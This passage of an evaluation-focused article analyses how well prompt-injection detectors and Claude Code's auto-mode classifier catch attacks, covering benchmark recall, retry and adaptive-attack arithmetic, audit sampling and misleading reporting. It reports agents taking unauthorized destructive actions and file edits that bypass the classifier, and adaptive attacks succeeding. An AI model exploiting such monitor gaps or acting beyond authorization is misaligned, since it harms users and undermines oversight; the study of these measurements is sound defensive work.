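Liu measured how much recall changes between attack populations. He ran fifteen released detectors on AgentDojo, on BIPIA and on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. He collected harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench by replaying the tool calls that solve each task, without using a language model. He then planted injections, replayed the same calls, and labeled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. He had first tried searching the outputs for the injected text, but AgentDojo re-wraps long text, so the search labeled every output carrying one particular attack as harmless.

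τ-bench has no injections of its own. Liu added InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions to product names, which a seller on a marketplace could write, and got 584 injected outputs.

Liu compared the detectors' recall at a false-positive rate of 1% because an agent reads far more harmless outputs than injected ones. The table shows six of the fifteen detectors.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
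|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

Horizon-Labs caught all 584 injections on τ-bench. The lower bound on its recall is 99.5% if the outputs are independent, or 95.3% if the 62 attack instructions are the units. Its recall on the other two benchmarks is far below both bounds. On BIPIA it was 37.7%, and chance can't explain the difference, because the interval would reach only about 47% even if the benchmark's 125 attack texts were the only independent units. The τ-bench bounds are still correct for InjecAgent's instructions in the product names of a simulated shop, but a buyer who read "100% recall, at least 95.3%" would probably expect them to apply more widely.

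A detector's rank on BIPIA was also a poor guide to its rank on the two agent benchmarks. Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of detectors has the same order on both benchmarks, −1 if every pair has the opposite order, and 0 if half the pairs agree. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, tau was 0.01, with 53 of the 105 pairs keeping their order. Using BIPIA scores to pick the better of two detectors on AgentDojo would therefore have worked about as well as tossing a coin. Tau was 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. None of the three values differs significantly from zero, but fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

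Liu's explanation is that a detector works on inputs that look like its training inputs. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA inputs, leads on BIPIA. Horizon-Labs was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions and leads on both agent benchmarks, even though Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the five training sources he searched. Detection also varies with the attacker's goal. Some BIPIA injections are instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector caught 39%, and no other approach that Liu broke down by goal caught more than 20%.

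False-positive rates carried over much better. Tau was 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks, so a detector that raised many false alarms on one tended to do so on the other.

The study is a single-author preprint, and its results come from simulated environments. Liu chose where to put the τ-bench injections, and he notes that placing them elsewhere, such as in product reviews, could favor other detectors. All the attacks are static (not adapted to the detector under test), so he treats his detection rates as upper bounds.

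Liu also set a separate threshold on each benchmark. Biswas set each detector's threshold once, to give a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, and kept it for other kinds of attack. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed 4 of 396 jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of its rules, for a recall of 99.0% and an exact lower bound of 97.7%. At the same threshold, it missed 104 of 150 injections that were hidden in documents and changed how the model answered, a recall of 31%. It also flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents, well above the 1% rate set on ordinary prompts.

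Biswas found miss rates from 1% to 97% across three detectors and four kinds of attack. The detectors assigned an average attack probability of 1% or less to the attacks they missed. An operator who sent inputs with borderline scores to a human reviewer would therefore have found few of the missed attacks.

### Actions the classifier never sees

A classifier can't catch an action it never receives. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026), Ji, Li and colleagues tested how much this matters for Claude Code's auto mode, which lets an agent edit files in its working directory without review. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, canceling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they could affect and how much damage a mistake would do.

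For each request, Ji and colleagues listed in advance which items the user had authorized the agent to change. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covered only that user's job for that ticket, though the cluster also held jobs with very similar names. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in an isolated container with simulated commands. It attempted 253 actions that would change something, and Ji and colleagues counted an action as unsafe if it touched anything not on the list.

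| | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier judged | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File edits that bypassed it | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0%. The classifier evaluated 91 unsafe actions and missed 64, or 70.3%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it evaluated, a false-positive rate of 31.9%.

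The two miss rates are related by

product miss rate = share that bypasses the classifier + (1 − that share) × classifier miss rate.

Of the 142 unsafe actions, 51 (36%) were file edits that never went through the classifier. The product would therefore have missed 36% of unsafe actions on these tasks even if the classifier had perfect recall. Testing the classifier alone could not have revealed this, however many attacks the test included.

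The agent edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects because it couldn't find the command it expected, not because it was trying to evade review. Of the 51 unsafe edits, 49 came from the task of clearing out stored files. Such edits are probably more common in the simulation than elsewhere, because its jobs and objects existed only as entries in project files. On a real cloud service, editing a local list usually deletes nothing. But some teams control their infrastructure through files in the project, and for them an unreviewed edit can have the same effect as a command.

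The labels are less certain than the counts. Claude Opus judged each action against the authorized list, and a human who checked 50 of the judgments agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues report that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. But if 12% of all 253 labels were wrong, or about 30, and every error had raised the miss rate as much as possible, the corrected rate would be about 69%, which is still high.

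Ji and colleagues make a weaker secondary claim, suggesting that the classifier reacts to the size of an operation instead of checking whether the user authorized it. They base this on a miss rate of 94.4% when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered the widest range. They write that the two confidence intervals don't overlap, but the intervals they report, 83.3% to 100% and 65.6% to 88.9%, do. They also acknowledge that the mix of tasks explains part of the trend.

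The 81.0% and 17% miss rates measure different things, so the 81.0% does not establish auto mode's true miss rate or show that Anthropic's 17% was mistaken. Ji and colleagues also say that the rates are not comparable, although they describe the 17% as a result on production traffic. The 17% comes from Anthropic's set of 52 real overeager actions and estimates how often the classifier allows an action that someone at Anthropic recognized as going too far. The 81.0% estimates how often the whole product allows an unsafe action when the request is vague and the forbidden items closely resemble the permitted ones.

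A test built from deliberately ambiguous tasks leaves out most of the easy cases. A classifier can detect an attempt to send passwords to a stranger from the command alone. To detect that a job belongs to a colleague, it needs ownership information, which is in tool outputs that auto mode's classifier doesn't receive. If 20% of the dangerous actions an operator's agents attempt are ambiguous, and the classifier misses 70.3% of those and 17% of the rest, it misses 27.7% overall. Neither study estimates the share of dangerous actions that are ambiguous, and it will differ between a team that mostly edits code and one that manages shared servers.

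In a later Anthropic study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of those commands, a miss rate of 11%. On synthetic attempts to send data out, the March classifier missed 5.7%. Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, so differences between the attacks don't explain all of the variation. Depending on which published rate they saw, a reader could expect auto mode to miss as few as one dangerous action in eighteen or as many as four in five.

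### Attackers who adapt and retry

Recall describes a single attempt, but an attacker who fails can try again. If the miss rate is m and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets past the classifier is

1 − (1 − m)^k.

If attempts are independent, an attacker's chance of getting at least one injection past a classifier with a 1% miss rate is 9.6% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. With a 0.1% miss rate, it is still 9.5% after 100 attempts. The agent may ignore an injection that the classifier misses, but the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, applies to attack success rates, where p is the success rate per attempt and n is the number of attempts.

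A perfect test score gives little assurance against retries. After n catches out of n, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Putting that into the formula gives an upper bound on the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through:

1 − 0.05^(k/n).

Even if all 584 catches on τ-bench were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that at least one of 100 attempts goes undetected is 40%. If the attacker makes as many attempts as the tester did, the bound is 95%, whatever the size of the test. To lower it to 5%, the tester needs about 58 test attacks, with no misses, for every attempt the attacker will make, or 5,841 for 100 attempts.

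Independence means each attempt is a fresh draw from the tested population. An attacker who resends the same text to a classifier that always gives it the same score gains nothing. In that case, a 1% miss rate means 1% of attacks always get through and the others never do, so the attacker needs 100 different attacks to reach the 63% chance that at least one gets through.

Published results show that retrying helps attackers a lot, but less than the formula predicts. The Claude Opus 4.6 rates mentioned earlier come from Anthropic's system card for that model, which has since been superseded. Anthropic used an adaptive attack tool from the security company Gray Swan and counted a goal as reached if at least one of 200 attempts succeeded.

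The table compares the formula's predictions with the measured rates. The data come from the same system card and from Gray Swan benchmark results for the older Opus 4.5, which The Decoder reported. All the rates are attack success rates against the agent, not classifier miss rates.

| Test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
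| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 9.7% | 200 | over 99.9% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, no safeguards | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.5, browser, no safeguards | 6.4% | 10 | 48% | 18.8% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured rates are lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Every 200-attempt rate in Anthropic's graphical-interface results is a multiple of 1/14, so the test probably had 14 goals, of which attackers reached 11 on Opus 4.6 without safeguards. All 200 attempts on each of the other three failed. By the rule of three, an attempt on one of those goals probably had at most a 1.5% chance of success. Once attackers have reached the easy goals, they have only goals left where attempts rarely work.

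In general, if scenario i has a success rate of p_i per attempt, the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. For a given average success rate, this share is highest when all scenarios are equally vulnerable. The simple formula, which uses the average rate for every scenario, therefore gives the worst case for attempts that don't improve. The Gray Swan results are consistent with this, since the measured rate was close to the prediction after 10 attempts but far below it after 100.

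With 14 goals, the exact two-sided interval for the 78.6% is 49% to 95%. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use, because the test used simplified scenarios and injections that the model was always able to find. In coding environments, the same attack tool never succeeded against Opus 4.6, even with 200 attempts per goal. The percentages reported for those environments suggest that the test had 40 goals, in which case the upper bound on the share of vulnerable goals would be 7.2%.

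Safeguards helped less against a persistent attacker. On the graphical interface, they lowered the attack success rate by 46% for a single attempt but by only 27% for 200 attempts, from 11 goals to 8. The difference of three goals is small, but retries should erode protection in this way, because a safeguard that halves the success rate of each attempt protects little if the attacker can make many more attempts.

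The exact bound assumes a fixed attack population, but an attacker who learns from failures changes that population in response to the classifier, and can succeed more often than the bound suggests. A classifier may catch 99% of a population, but an attacker who finds one attack in the remaining 1% can use it every time. Recall on that attacker's later attempts may then be close to zero. Liu cites *The attacker moves second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defenses tested. In August 2026, a researcher reported a repeatable attack on auto mode. Trajectory Labs had no successes against auto mode, but this doesn't contradict the report, because its attacks had been optimized against an older model.

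An operator can limit retries. Auto mode, for example, returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. With a 1% miss rate and independent attempts, an attacker has a 3% chance of getting through in three attempts and an 18% chance in twenty. Each block can also alert the operator, and the attacker should expect about 99 blocks before the first success. These limits don't help if the detector is open, because anyone can download it and test attacks privately, and the operator may see only the attack that works.

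### Is 99% detection worth having?

Simon Willison, the software developer who questioned the Trajectory Labs results, has argued since 2022 that 99% is not good enough for security. He answers people who say a 99% effective defense against prompt injection is still worthwhile, because no security fix is perfect, with the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Programmers prevent this with parameterized queries, which keep the data separate from the command. If a programmer applies them incorrectly, someone can report the mistake, and fixing it restores full protection. Willison argues that if defenses against SQL injection were only 99% effective, no activity that relies on a relational database would be safe.

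The retry arithmetic supports his argument. Fixing a classifier's miss also achieves less than fixing a query that is vulnerable to SQL injection, because the corrected query is safe from every such injection, while a new classifier rule may stop only the attack that prompted it.

Whether an imperfect classifier is worth using depends on what it replaces. Anthropic writes that its classifier "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable", because many users had turned off permission prompts. Careful human review would be better, but few people keep it up. In the study with paid testers, humans blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a human had approved, and humans blocked six that auto mode had allowed. The testers may have been less careful in an environment set up for the study than they would be with their own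 files, but the gap is very large.

In his August 2026 comments, Willison pointed out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous actions through, but agreed that it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between accidents and attacks. Only attackers search for the classifier's weak points. If an agent would otherwise cause 1,000 harmful accidents, a classifier with 99% recall leaves about 10, and one with 89% recall leaves 110. Against an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts, 99% recall only reduces the chance of a breach from near certainty to 63%. The same recall figure can therefore justify using a classifier against accidents without justifying reliance on it against attackers.

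Layering imperfect defenses can stop more attacks, but multiplying their miss rates overstates the protection when they share weaknesses. An injection against auto mode has to get past the probe, the agent and the action classifier. Anthropic argues that the protection from these layers compounds, partly because the action classifier never sees the injected text. If two layers each missed 1% of attacks independently, only one attack in 10,000 would pass both. But Biswas's three detectors, which came from two vendors, all had their highest miss rate on the same kind of injection, as did a language model that he used as a fourth detector.

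Agents have also become harder to attack. In Anthropic's browser tests with an adaptive attacker, improved safeguards cut the attack success rate on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The upper bound on the share of vulnerable scenarios is 2.3%, if the scenarios are independent and represent what attackers will try. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to the same article.

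For prompt injection, the closest equivalent to a parameterized query is a design that doesn't depend on recognizing attacks. Liu mentions systems that keep untrusted text away from the component that plans the agent's actions, and he recommends using a detector alongside such defenses. But Anthropic describes its sandbox, which confines the agent's tools, as safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation. Willison's standard is reasonable where an operator can accept those limits. An agent that has to read strangers' messages and act on them with its user's credentials can't be isolated as fully, so its operator may have to rely on an imperfect classifier while limiting how often an attacker can try and how much damage one success can do.

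## How can detection be measured in real use?

An operator's own logs contain the attacks that matter most, but the logs are unlabeled. People review the calls that the classifier flags, so the operator learns how many attacks the classifier caught. Few people review the calls it passed, which include every missed attack. Recall depends on the number of missed attacks as well as the number caught, so the operator can't compute it from alerts alone.

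No statistical method can determine from the flagged calls alone how many attacks a classifier missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by comparing two cases with the same flagged calls. In one, every unflagged call is safe, and in the other, every unflagged call is an attack. A reviewer who looks only at the flagged calls can't tell the two cases apart, so any valid upper limit on the number of misses has to allow for every unflagged call being an attack.

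### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a screening test. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) explains that doctors are more likely to order the definitive examination for patients who test positive, because they presume those patients are ill. If researchers then compute recall from only the examined patients, they leave out most of the people the test missed. This error is called partial verification bias.

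Let r be true recall, v₁ the share of caught attacks that someone reviews, and v₀ the share of missed attacks that someone reviews. Then

apparent recall = (r × v₁) / (r × v₁ + (1 − r) × v₀).

If nobody reviews unflagged calls, v₀ is zero and apparent recall is 100%, however many attacks the classifier misses. Reviewing a small share of unflagged calls hardly helps if the analyst pools all the reviewed calls. Suppose a classifier catches 100 attacks and misses 100, and the team reviews every flagged call and a random 1% of the unflagged ones. The team will find about one of the missed attacks, so pooled recall will be about 100/101, or 99%, when true recall is 50%.

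Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, measured this error in simulations of algorithms that search medical records for a disease. Pooling the reviewed patients overstated recall by an average of 12.9 percentage points across 162 scenarios. Weighting each patient by the inverse of their chance of being reviewed reduced the error to about half a percentage point. In the example above, this weighting counts the one attack found in a 1% sample as 100 attacks, which gives the correct recall of 50%.

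### Auditing the traffic nobody flagged

The remedy is to draw a random sample of unflagged calls and have someone label them. Lawyers who use software to screen documents do the same with the documents the software discards. If the team has reviewed all the flags and confirmed A attacks among them, and the audit limits the number of missed attacks to at most M, then

lower bound on recall = A / (A + M).

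When the audit finds no attacks, M comes from the hypergeometric calculation for a finite list, with the unflagged calls as the list. Take a classifier with 100 confirmed attacks among its flags and one million unflagged calls, of which the team audits 10,000 and finds no attack. If 298 attacks remained among the million, an audit of this size would still find none about 5% of the time. With 299 the chance falls below 5%. M is therefore 298, and the lower bound on recall is 100/398, or 25%. (The simpler binomial formula gives almost the same limit, 299.5.)

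Finding no attacks in 10,000 audited unflagged calls shows that at most about 0.03% of unflagged calls are attacks. Among a million unflagged calls, that could still mean 300 missed attacks, three times the number the classifier caught.

| Unflagged calls audited, none an attack | Attacks that may remain | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 298 | 25% |
| 50,000 | 58 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 28 | 78% |
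| 221,000 | 11 | 90% |
| 394,000 | 5 | 95% |
| 777,000 | 1 | 99% |

To support 90% recall, the team has to audit more than a fifth of its unflagged traffic. A test set supports the same figure with 29 attacks, because every item in it is an attack. Waiting for more traffic doesn't reduce the number of calls to audit, which depends mainly on how rare attacks are. With ten million unflagged calls and 1,000 confirmed attacks, the team would need to audit about 264,000 calls.

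Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's own example needs only 800 labels because roughly 6% of its sentences are relevant, compared with about one call in 10,000 in the example above. A filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for human review. Auditors label 300 of the rejected sentences and find none that are relevant, and label 500 of the selected ones and find 100 that are. The upper bound on relevant sentences the filter missed is 853. Because the auditors labeled only a sample of the selected sentences, they also need a lower bound on the number of relevant ones there, which is 4,983. Each bound is allowed half of the permitted 5% error, so together they show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 85.4%.

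Even when an audit finds attacks, its estimate of recall is imprecise. If the 10,000 audited calls include one attack, the best estimate is 100 missed attacks and a recall of 50%, but the lower bound falls to about 17%. Tang and colleagues show how widely such estimates vary, using data on breast cancer patients whose records had all been reviewed. An algorithm had detected 63% of recurrences within three years. They repeatedly sampled 125 of the patients it had not flagged and estimated recall from each sample. The middle 95% of estimates ran from about 45% to 87%.

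An audit needs weaker assumptions than a test set in one respect. The only randomness in the calculation comes from which calls are drawn, so the bound holds for the audited period's traffic even if all the missed attacks share one payload. The bound also covers the attacks the operator actually faced in that period, though it doesn't cover next month's attackers. If the audited pool includes calls that never reach the classifier, such as auto mode's file edits, the bound applies to the whole product, not just the classifier.

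The sample must be random, and the auditors must recognize an attack when they read one. To account for auditors who spot only a share s of the attacks in the sample, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the binomial limit on missed attacks by s. If auditors spot 80%, the limit in the example rises from 300 to about 375, and the lower bound on recall falls from 25% to 21%. An auditor who has read several thousand harmless calls in a row may spot far fewer than 80% of attacks.

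### Looking where misses are likely

A team can try to label fewer calls by auditing suspicious ones more heavily. In a stratified audit, it divides the unflagged calls into groups by risk score, samples each group separately, and adds up the estimated numbers of missed attacks. The usual rule, Neyman allocation, makes each group's sample size proportional to the number of calls in the group times the standard deviation of their labels, so groups where attacks are more common are sampled at a higher rate.

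Suppose the classifier missed 100 attacks, with 90 among the 20,000 unflagged calls with the highest risk scores and ten among the other 980,000. The rule assigns about 3,000 of the 10,000 audits to the high-scoring group and 7,000 to the rest. The standard error of the estimated number of misses is then about 44, compared with 100 for a simple random audit, so 2,000 stratified audits would be as precise as 10,000 random ones.

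This saving depends on a score that ranks missed attacks highly, and the classifier's own score may not do that. The detectors Biswas tested gave very low scores to the attacks they missed. A slower model, or a rule based on what a command can damage, might rank them higher. Even a strong risk signal reduced the error by only about 4% in Tang and colleagues' simulations, and with the real cancer records the stratified design did not consistently beat simple random sampling.

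Stratifying also doesn't improve the guaranteed bound when the audit finds nothing. If the 3,000 and 7,000 audits above are all clean, and the two groups split the permitted error equally, up to 22 attacks may remain in the small group and 514 in the large one. The lower bound on recall is 16%, worse than the 25% from a simple random audit, because stratifying leaves fewer audits for the large group. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's limit on adaptive audits applies here too. To rule out 12 or more misses among a million calls, any procedure that always passes a flawless classifier needs about 79,000 audits on average, unless the team makes assumptions about where the misses are. Stratification is useful for estimating recall, but a guarantee still requires labeling a large share of the traffic.

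### How Anthropic collected its 52 real actions

Most operators can't label 221,000 calls, so they collect known incidents instead. Anthropic took its 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or the action "was flagged post-hoc". It says the set is small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone then has to capture and label the attempt. Anthropic calls the resulting 17% miss rate "the honest number", and the actions are more realistic than synthetic ones.

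The set includes only actions that somebody or something recognized as dangerous. If an employee approved a dangerous command and nobody noticed afterward, the set leaves it out. That may be common, since users accept 93% of permission prompts. The exact interval for the 17% can't account for this selection because it assumes the 52 actions are a random sample of all overeager actions.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions, 200 obvious and 800 subtle, and people notice 40 of the obvious ones and 12 of the subtle ones. If the classifier catches 38 of those 40 and 5 of those 12, its measured recall is 43/52, or 83%, the same as Anthropic's. But at those rates it would catch only about 52% of all 1,000 actions.

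The bias could also run the other way if employees tended to deny borderline actions that are harder than average for a classifier to judge. Anthropic doesn't say who or what later flagged the actions, which matters because a model similar to the classifier would tend to flag actions the classifier also recognizes. The set comes from one company's employees, and it consists of cases where an agent overstepped on its own, so it provides little evidence about recall on prompt injections.

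Anthropic also ran the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from employees and reports a false-positive rate of 0.4%, or about 40 blocked calls. It doesn't report an audit of the other 9,960. If someone had labeled them all and found nothing dangerous, the upper bound on the share of passed calls that are dangerous would be 0.03%. Calculating a bound on recall would also require the number of dangerous calls the classifier blocked in the same traffic.

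A later comparison by Anthropic has a similar gap because it covers only sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety pipeline had flagged for review. Among these, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. If the pipeline was more likely to flag harmless sessions in auto mode than those with manual approval, for example, auto mode's percentage would be lower even if its users suffered just as much harm.

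### Planting known attacks

Researchers who plant attacks don't have to search for misses, because they know where every attack is. Anthropic did this in a study with 1,053 paid testers, and nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved a planted command. Auto mode blocked the planted command in 937 of 1,053 cases, which gives a lower bound on recall of about 87% if the commands were independent. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so there may be far fewer than 1,053 independent trials.

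Attacks planted in real surroundings are more realistic than benchmark items, but the tester still chooses them, so recall on them may differ from recall on actions that agents attempt by themselves. The commands planted to test auto mode were chosen to be clearly dangerous, and auto mode may catch a smaller share of agents' subtler actions. Apollo Research designed its planted failures to find the classifier's weak points, so recall on those could be lower than in real use.

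Planted attacks are very good for detecting a broken system. If a software update stops some calls from reaching the classifier, regularly planted attacks will reveal it within days, while an audit of 10,000 calls might find nothing. A team can also use planted attacks to check its auditors. If it hides 59 attacks among the calls it audits and the auditors find them all, the lower bound on the auditors' detection rate is 95%, at least for attacks like the planted ones. The team can use that figure for s in the correction above, provided it divides the permitted error between the two bounds.

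### Why most flags are false alarms

The flags have to be reviewed as well, and when attacks are rare most of that work goes into false alarms. The share of flags that are real attacks, called precision, depends on recall, on the false-positive rate and on the base rate, which is the share of all calls that are attacks:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate).

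If one in 10,000 calls is an attack, a classifier with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 0.4% would flag all 100 attacks in a million calls, along with about 4,000 of the 999,900 safe calls. Only 100 of the roughly 4,100 flagged calls, or 2.4%, would be attacks.

| Base rate | Share of flags that are real attacks | False flags per real one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 72% | 0.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 4 |
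| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4% | 40 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.25% | 400 |

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security. He began with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and calculated that a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He concluded that the false-alarm rate, more than the detection rate, limits how useful an intrusion detector can be. The same limit applies in the example above, where recall is already perfect and precision can improve only if false positives fall. The false-positive rate would have to drop from 0.4% to 0.01% for half the flags to be real.

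In recent tests, detectors for AI agents raised many false alerts when attacks were rare. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a prompt injection detector that ranked attacks above harmless inputs almost perfectly had a precision of 89.3% when one input in ten was an attack, but only 7.0% when one in 1,000 was. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of agent runs were under attack. The mix of harmless runs mattered as much as the base rate, because several detectors flagged certain difficult harmless runs more often than ordinary ones. Precision measured on one company's traffic may therefore not hold at another, even if attacks are equally common at both.

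Operators rarely know their base rate of attacks, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible rates. It also suggests using the detector only on high-stakes decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of its inputs. Auto mode's exemptions for read-only actions and project edits have a similar effect because they leave fewer safe calls to flag by mistake.

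### What false alarms do to reviewers

If a person decides what happens to each flag, an attack is stopped only when the classifier flags it and the reviewer agrees:

detection by the whole system = classifier recall × share of real flags the reviewer acts on.

Reviewers who find nothing wrong in 40 cases out of 41 are likely to become less careful. In the study with paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. If reviewers blocked the same shares of the attacks flagged by a perfect classifier, the whole system would detect about 17% of attacks early in a session and about 5% later.

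Reviewers would probably do better than that, because the testers were approving routine prompts without a warning that a classifier had found something suspicious. Claude Code's users look more closely at some requests, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Even so, a developer who accepts more false alarms to gain a little recall may lose more detections through reviewers' inattention than the classifier gains.

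Fatigue also distorts the measurements, because a tired reviewer can record a real attack as a false alarm, which makes the count of confirmed attacks too low. In the audit example, if reviewers had confirmed only 50 of the 100 attacks among the flags, the lower bound on the classifier's recall would have been 14% instead of 25%.

Auto mode avoids most of this reviewing by sending blocks back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. A false positive then causes a retry rather than a human review. As a result, no one routinely checks whether blocks were correct, so an operator who wants to measure recall has to audit a sample of the blocked calls as well as the passed ones.

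## Which reporting errors are common, and what should a report state?

A sound test can still lead to a misleading claim if the write-up omits a count or uses the wrong denominator. Readers can sometimes work out a missing count from the other figures.

### Recall without a false-positive rate

Mozilla.ai's 2025 comparison of open detectors, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, gives three of them a recall of 1.0 on 11,250 emails containing injections. One comes from the company Deepset, and the other two are versions of a detector called Jasper. The results table has columns for recall, precision and the F1 score, which combines the two, but none for the false-positive rate. A reader can calculate it from the precision:

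false flags = attacks caught × (1 / precision − 1).

Quoting recall alone is a reporting error because it leaves out false positives. Deepset's precision was 0.64, so it wrongly flagged about 6,300 of the 11,248 harmless prompts in the test, or 56%. Mozilla.ai points out that many of the high-recall detectors had high false-positive rates.

Precision and F1 are poor substitutes for the false-positive rate because they depend on the mix of attacks and harmless items. Mozilla.ai ran a second test with the same harmless prompts and 22,550 tables containing injections. Deepset's precision rose to 0.78 because this test had twice as many attacks for each harmless prompt, but the formula gives almost the same false-positive rate, about 57%. A detector that flagged everything would have had an F1 score of 0.80 on this test.

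Liu left two detectors out of his study because they flagged every harmless excerpt from software README files. One was Deepset's deberta-v3-base-injection. Mozilla.ai names only the developer and base model of the detector it used. Both match, so it is probably the same detector, but neither source confirms this. Liu tested a Jasper detector built on the same base model, and it flagged 99.9% of ordinary harmless text. At a threshold that limited false positives to 1%, it caught only 4.9% of the injections in BIPIA, the benchmark from which Mozilla.ai took its emails and tables.

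The harmless items also have to resemble the attacks. Mozilla.ai's attacks were emails and tables, while its harmless items were prompts from another dataset. A detector that flagged every email and table would have had perfect recall and no false positives without recognizing any injections. A fair test uses the same kinds of emails with and without injections, and reports recall at a threshold the developer set in advance to keep false positives low.

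### Attacks that drop out of the denominator

A developer can reach 100% recall by excluding attacks that the system cannot handle. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a policy engine that runs an agent's commands in a sandbox and checks their effects against written rules. The paper reports 100% recall on 344 "in-scope" attack runs. If those runs were independent, the lower bound would be 99.1%. A run was in scope if the researchers could replay it and all its actions took place in the foreground, where the engine could trace them and had a model of their effects. The claim therefore doesn't cover attacks that use background processes or database queries, or attacks that break no rule at the level of files and network connections.

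The paper's abstract includes the words "in-scope", but a product page or news story could easily omit them. If a test starts with 444 attacks and the developer excludes 100 that the classifier would have missed, the developer can report 100% recall (344 out of 344), although recall on the full set is 77%. A report should give the number of attacks at the start, the number excluded for each reason, and the number left. Readers who face the excluded attacks can then count them as misses.

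Results can omit timeouts and refusals in the same way. A classifier that calls a language model may time out, or the model may refuse to judge a malicious text. Some evaluation scripts skip these items because there is no verdict to score. Suppose a classifier flags 297 of 300 attacks and times out on the other three. Leaving out the timeouts gives 297 out of 297, with a lower bound of 99.0%. If the product lets an action through when the classifier times out, the correct result is 297 out of 300, with a lower bound of 97.4%.

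How to score a timeout depends on what the product does next. If the product blocks the action, a timeout on an attack counts as a detection, but a timeout on a harmless item must count as a false positive. Sistla and colleagues treat timeouts as allowed actions, the less favorable choice for recall. They also report that only one attack run timed out, after the engine had already blocked it, so readers can see that the choice did not affect the result.

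### Percentages without counts

An exact interval requires the number of misses and the number of trials, which often can't be recovered from a percentage alone. For example, Anthropic published a 6.6% miss rate for the first stage of auto mode's classifier on 52 real actions, but no whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6%. Leaving out some of the actions wouldn't explain the figure, because the smallest test that can give 6.6% has 61 items, with four misses. If Anthropic averaged over repeated runs of all 52 actions, it needed at least seven runs, which would give 6.6% with 24 misses in 364 trials. The post doesn't mention repeated runs. The lower bound on the first stage's recall would be about 86% with three misses out of 52 and 83% with four.

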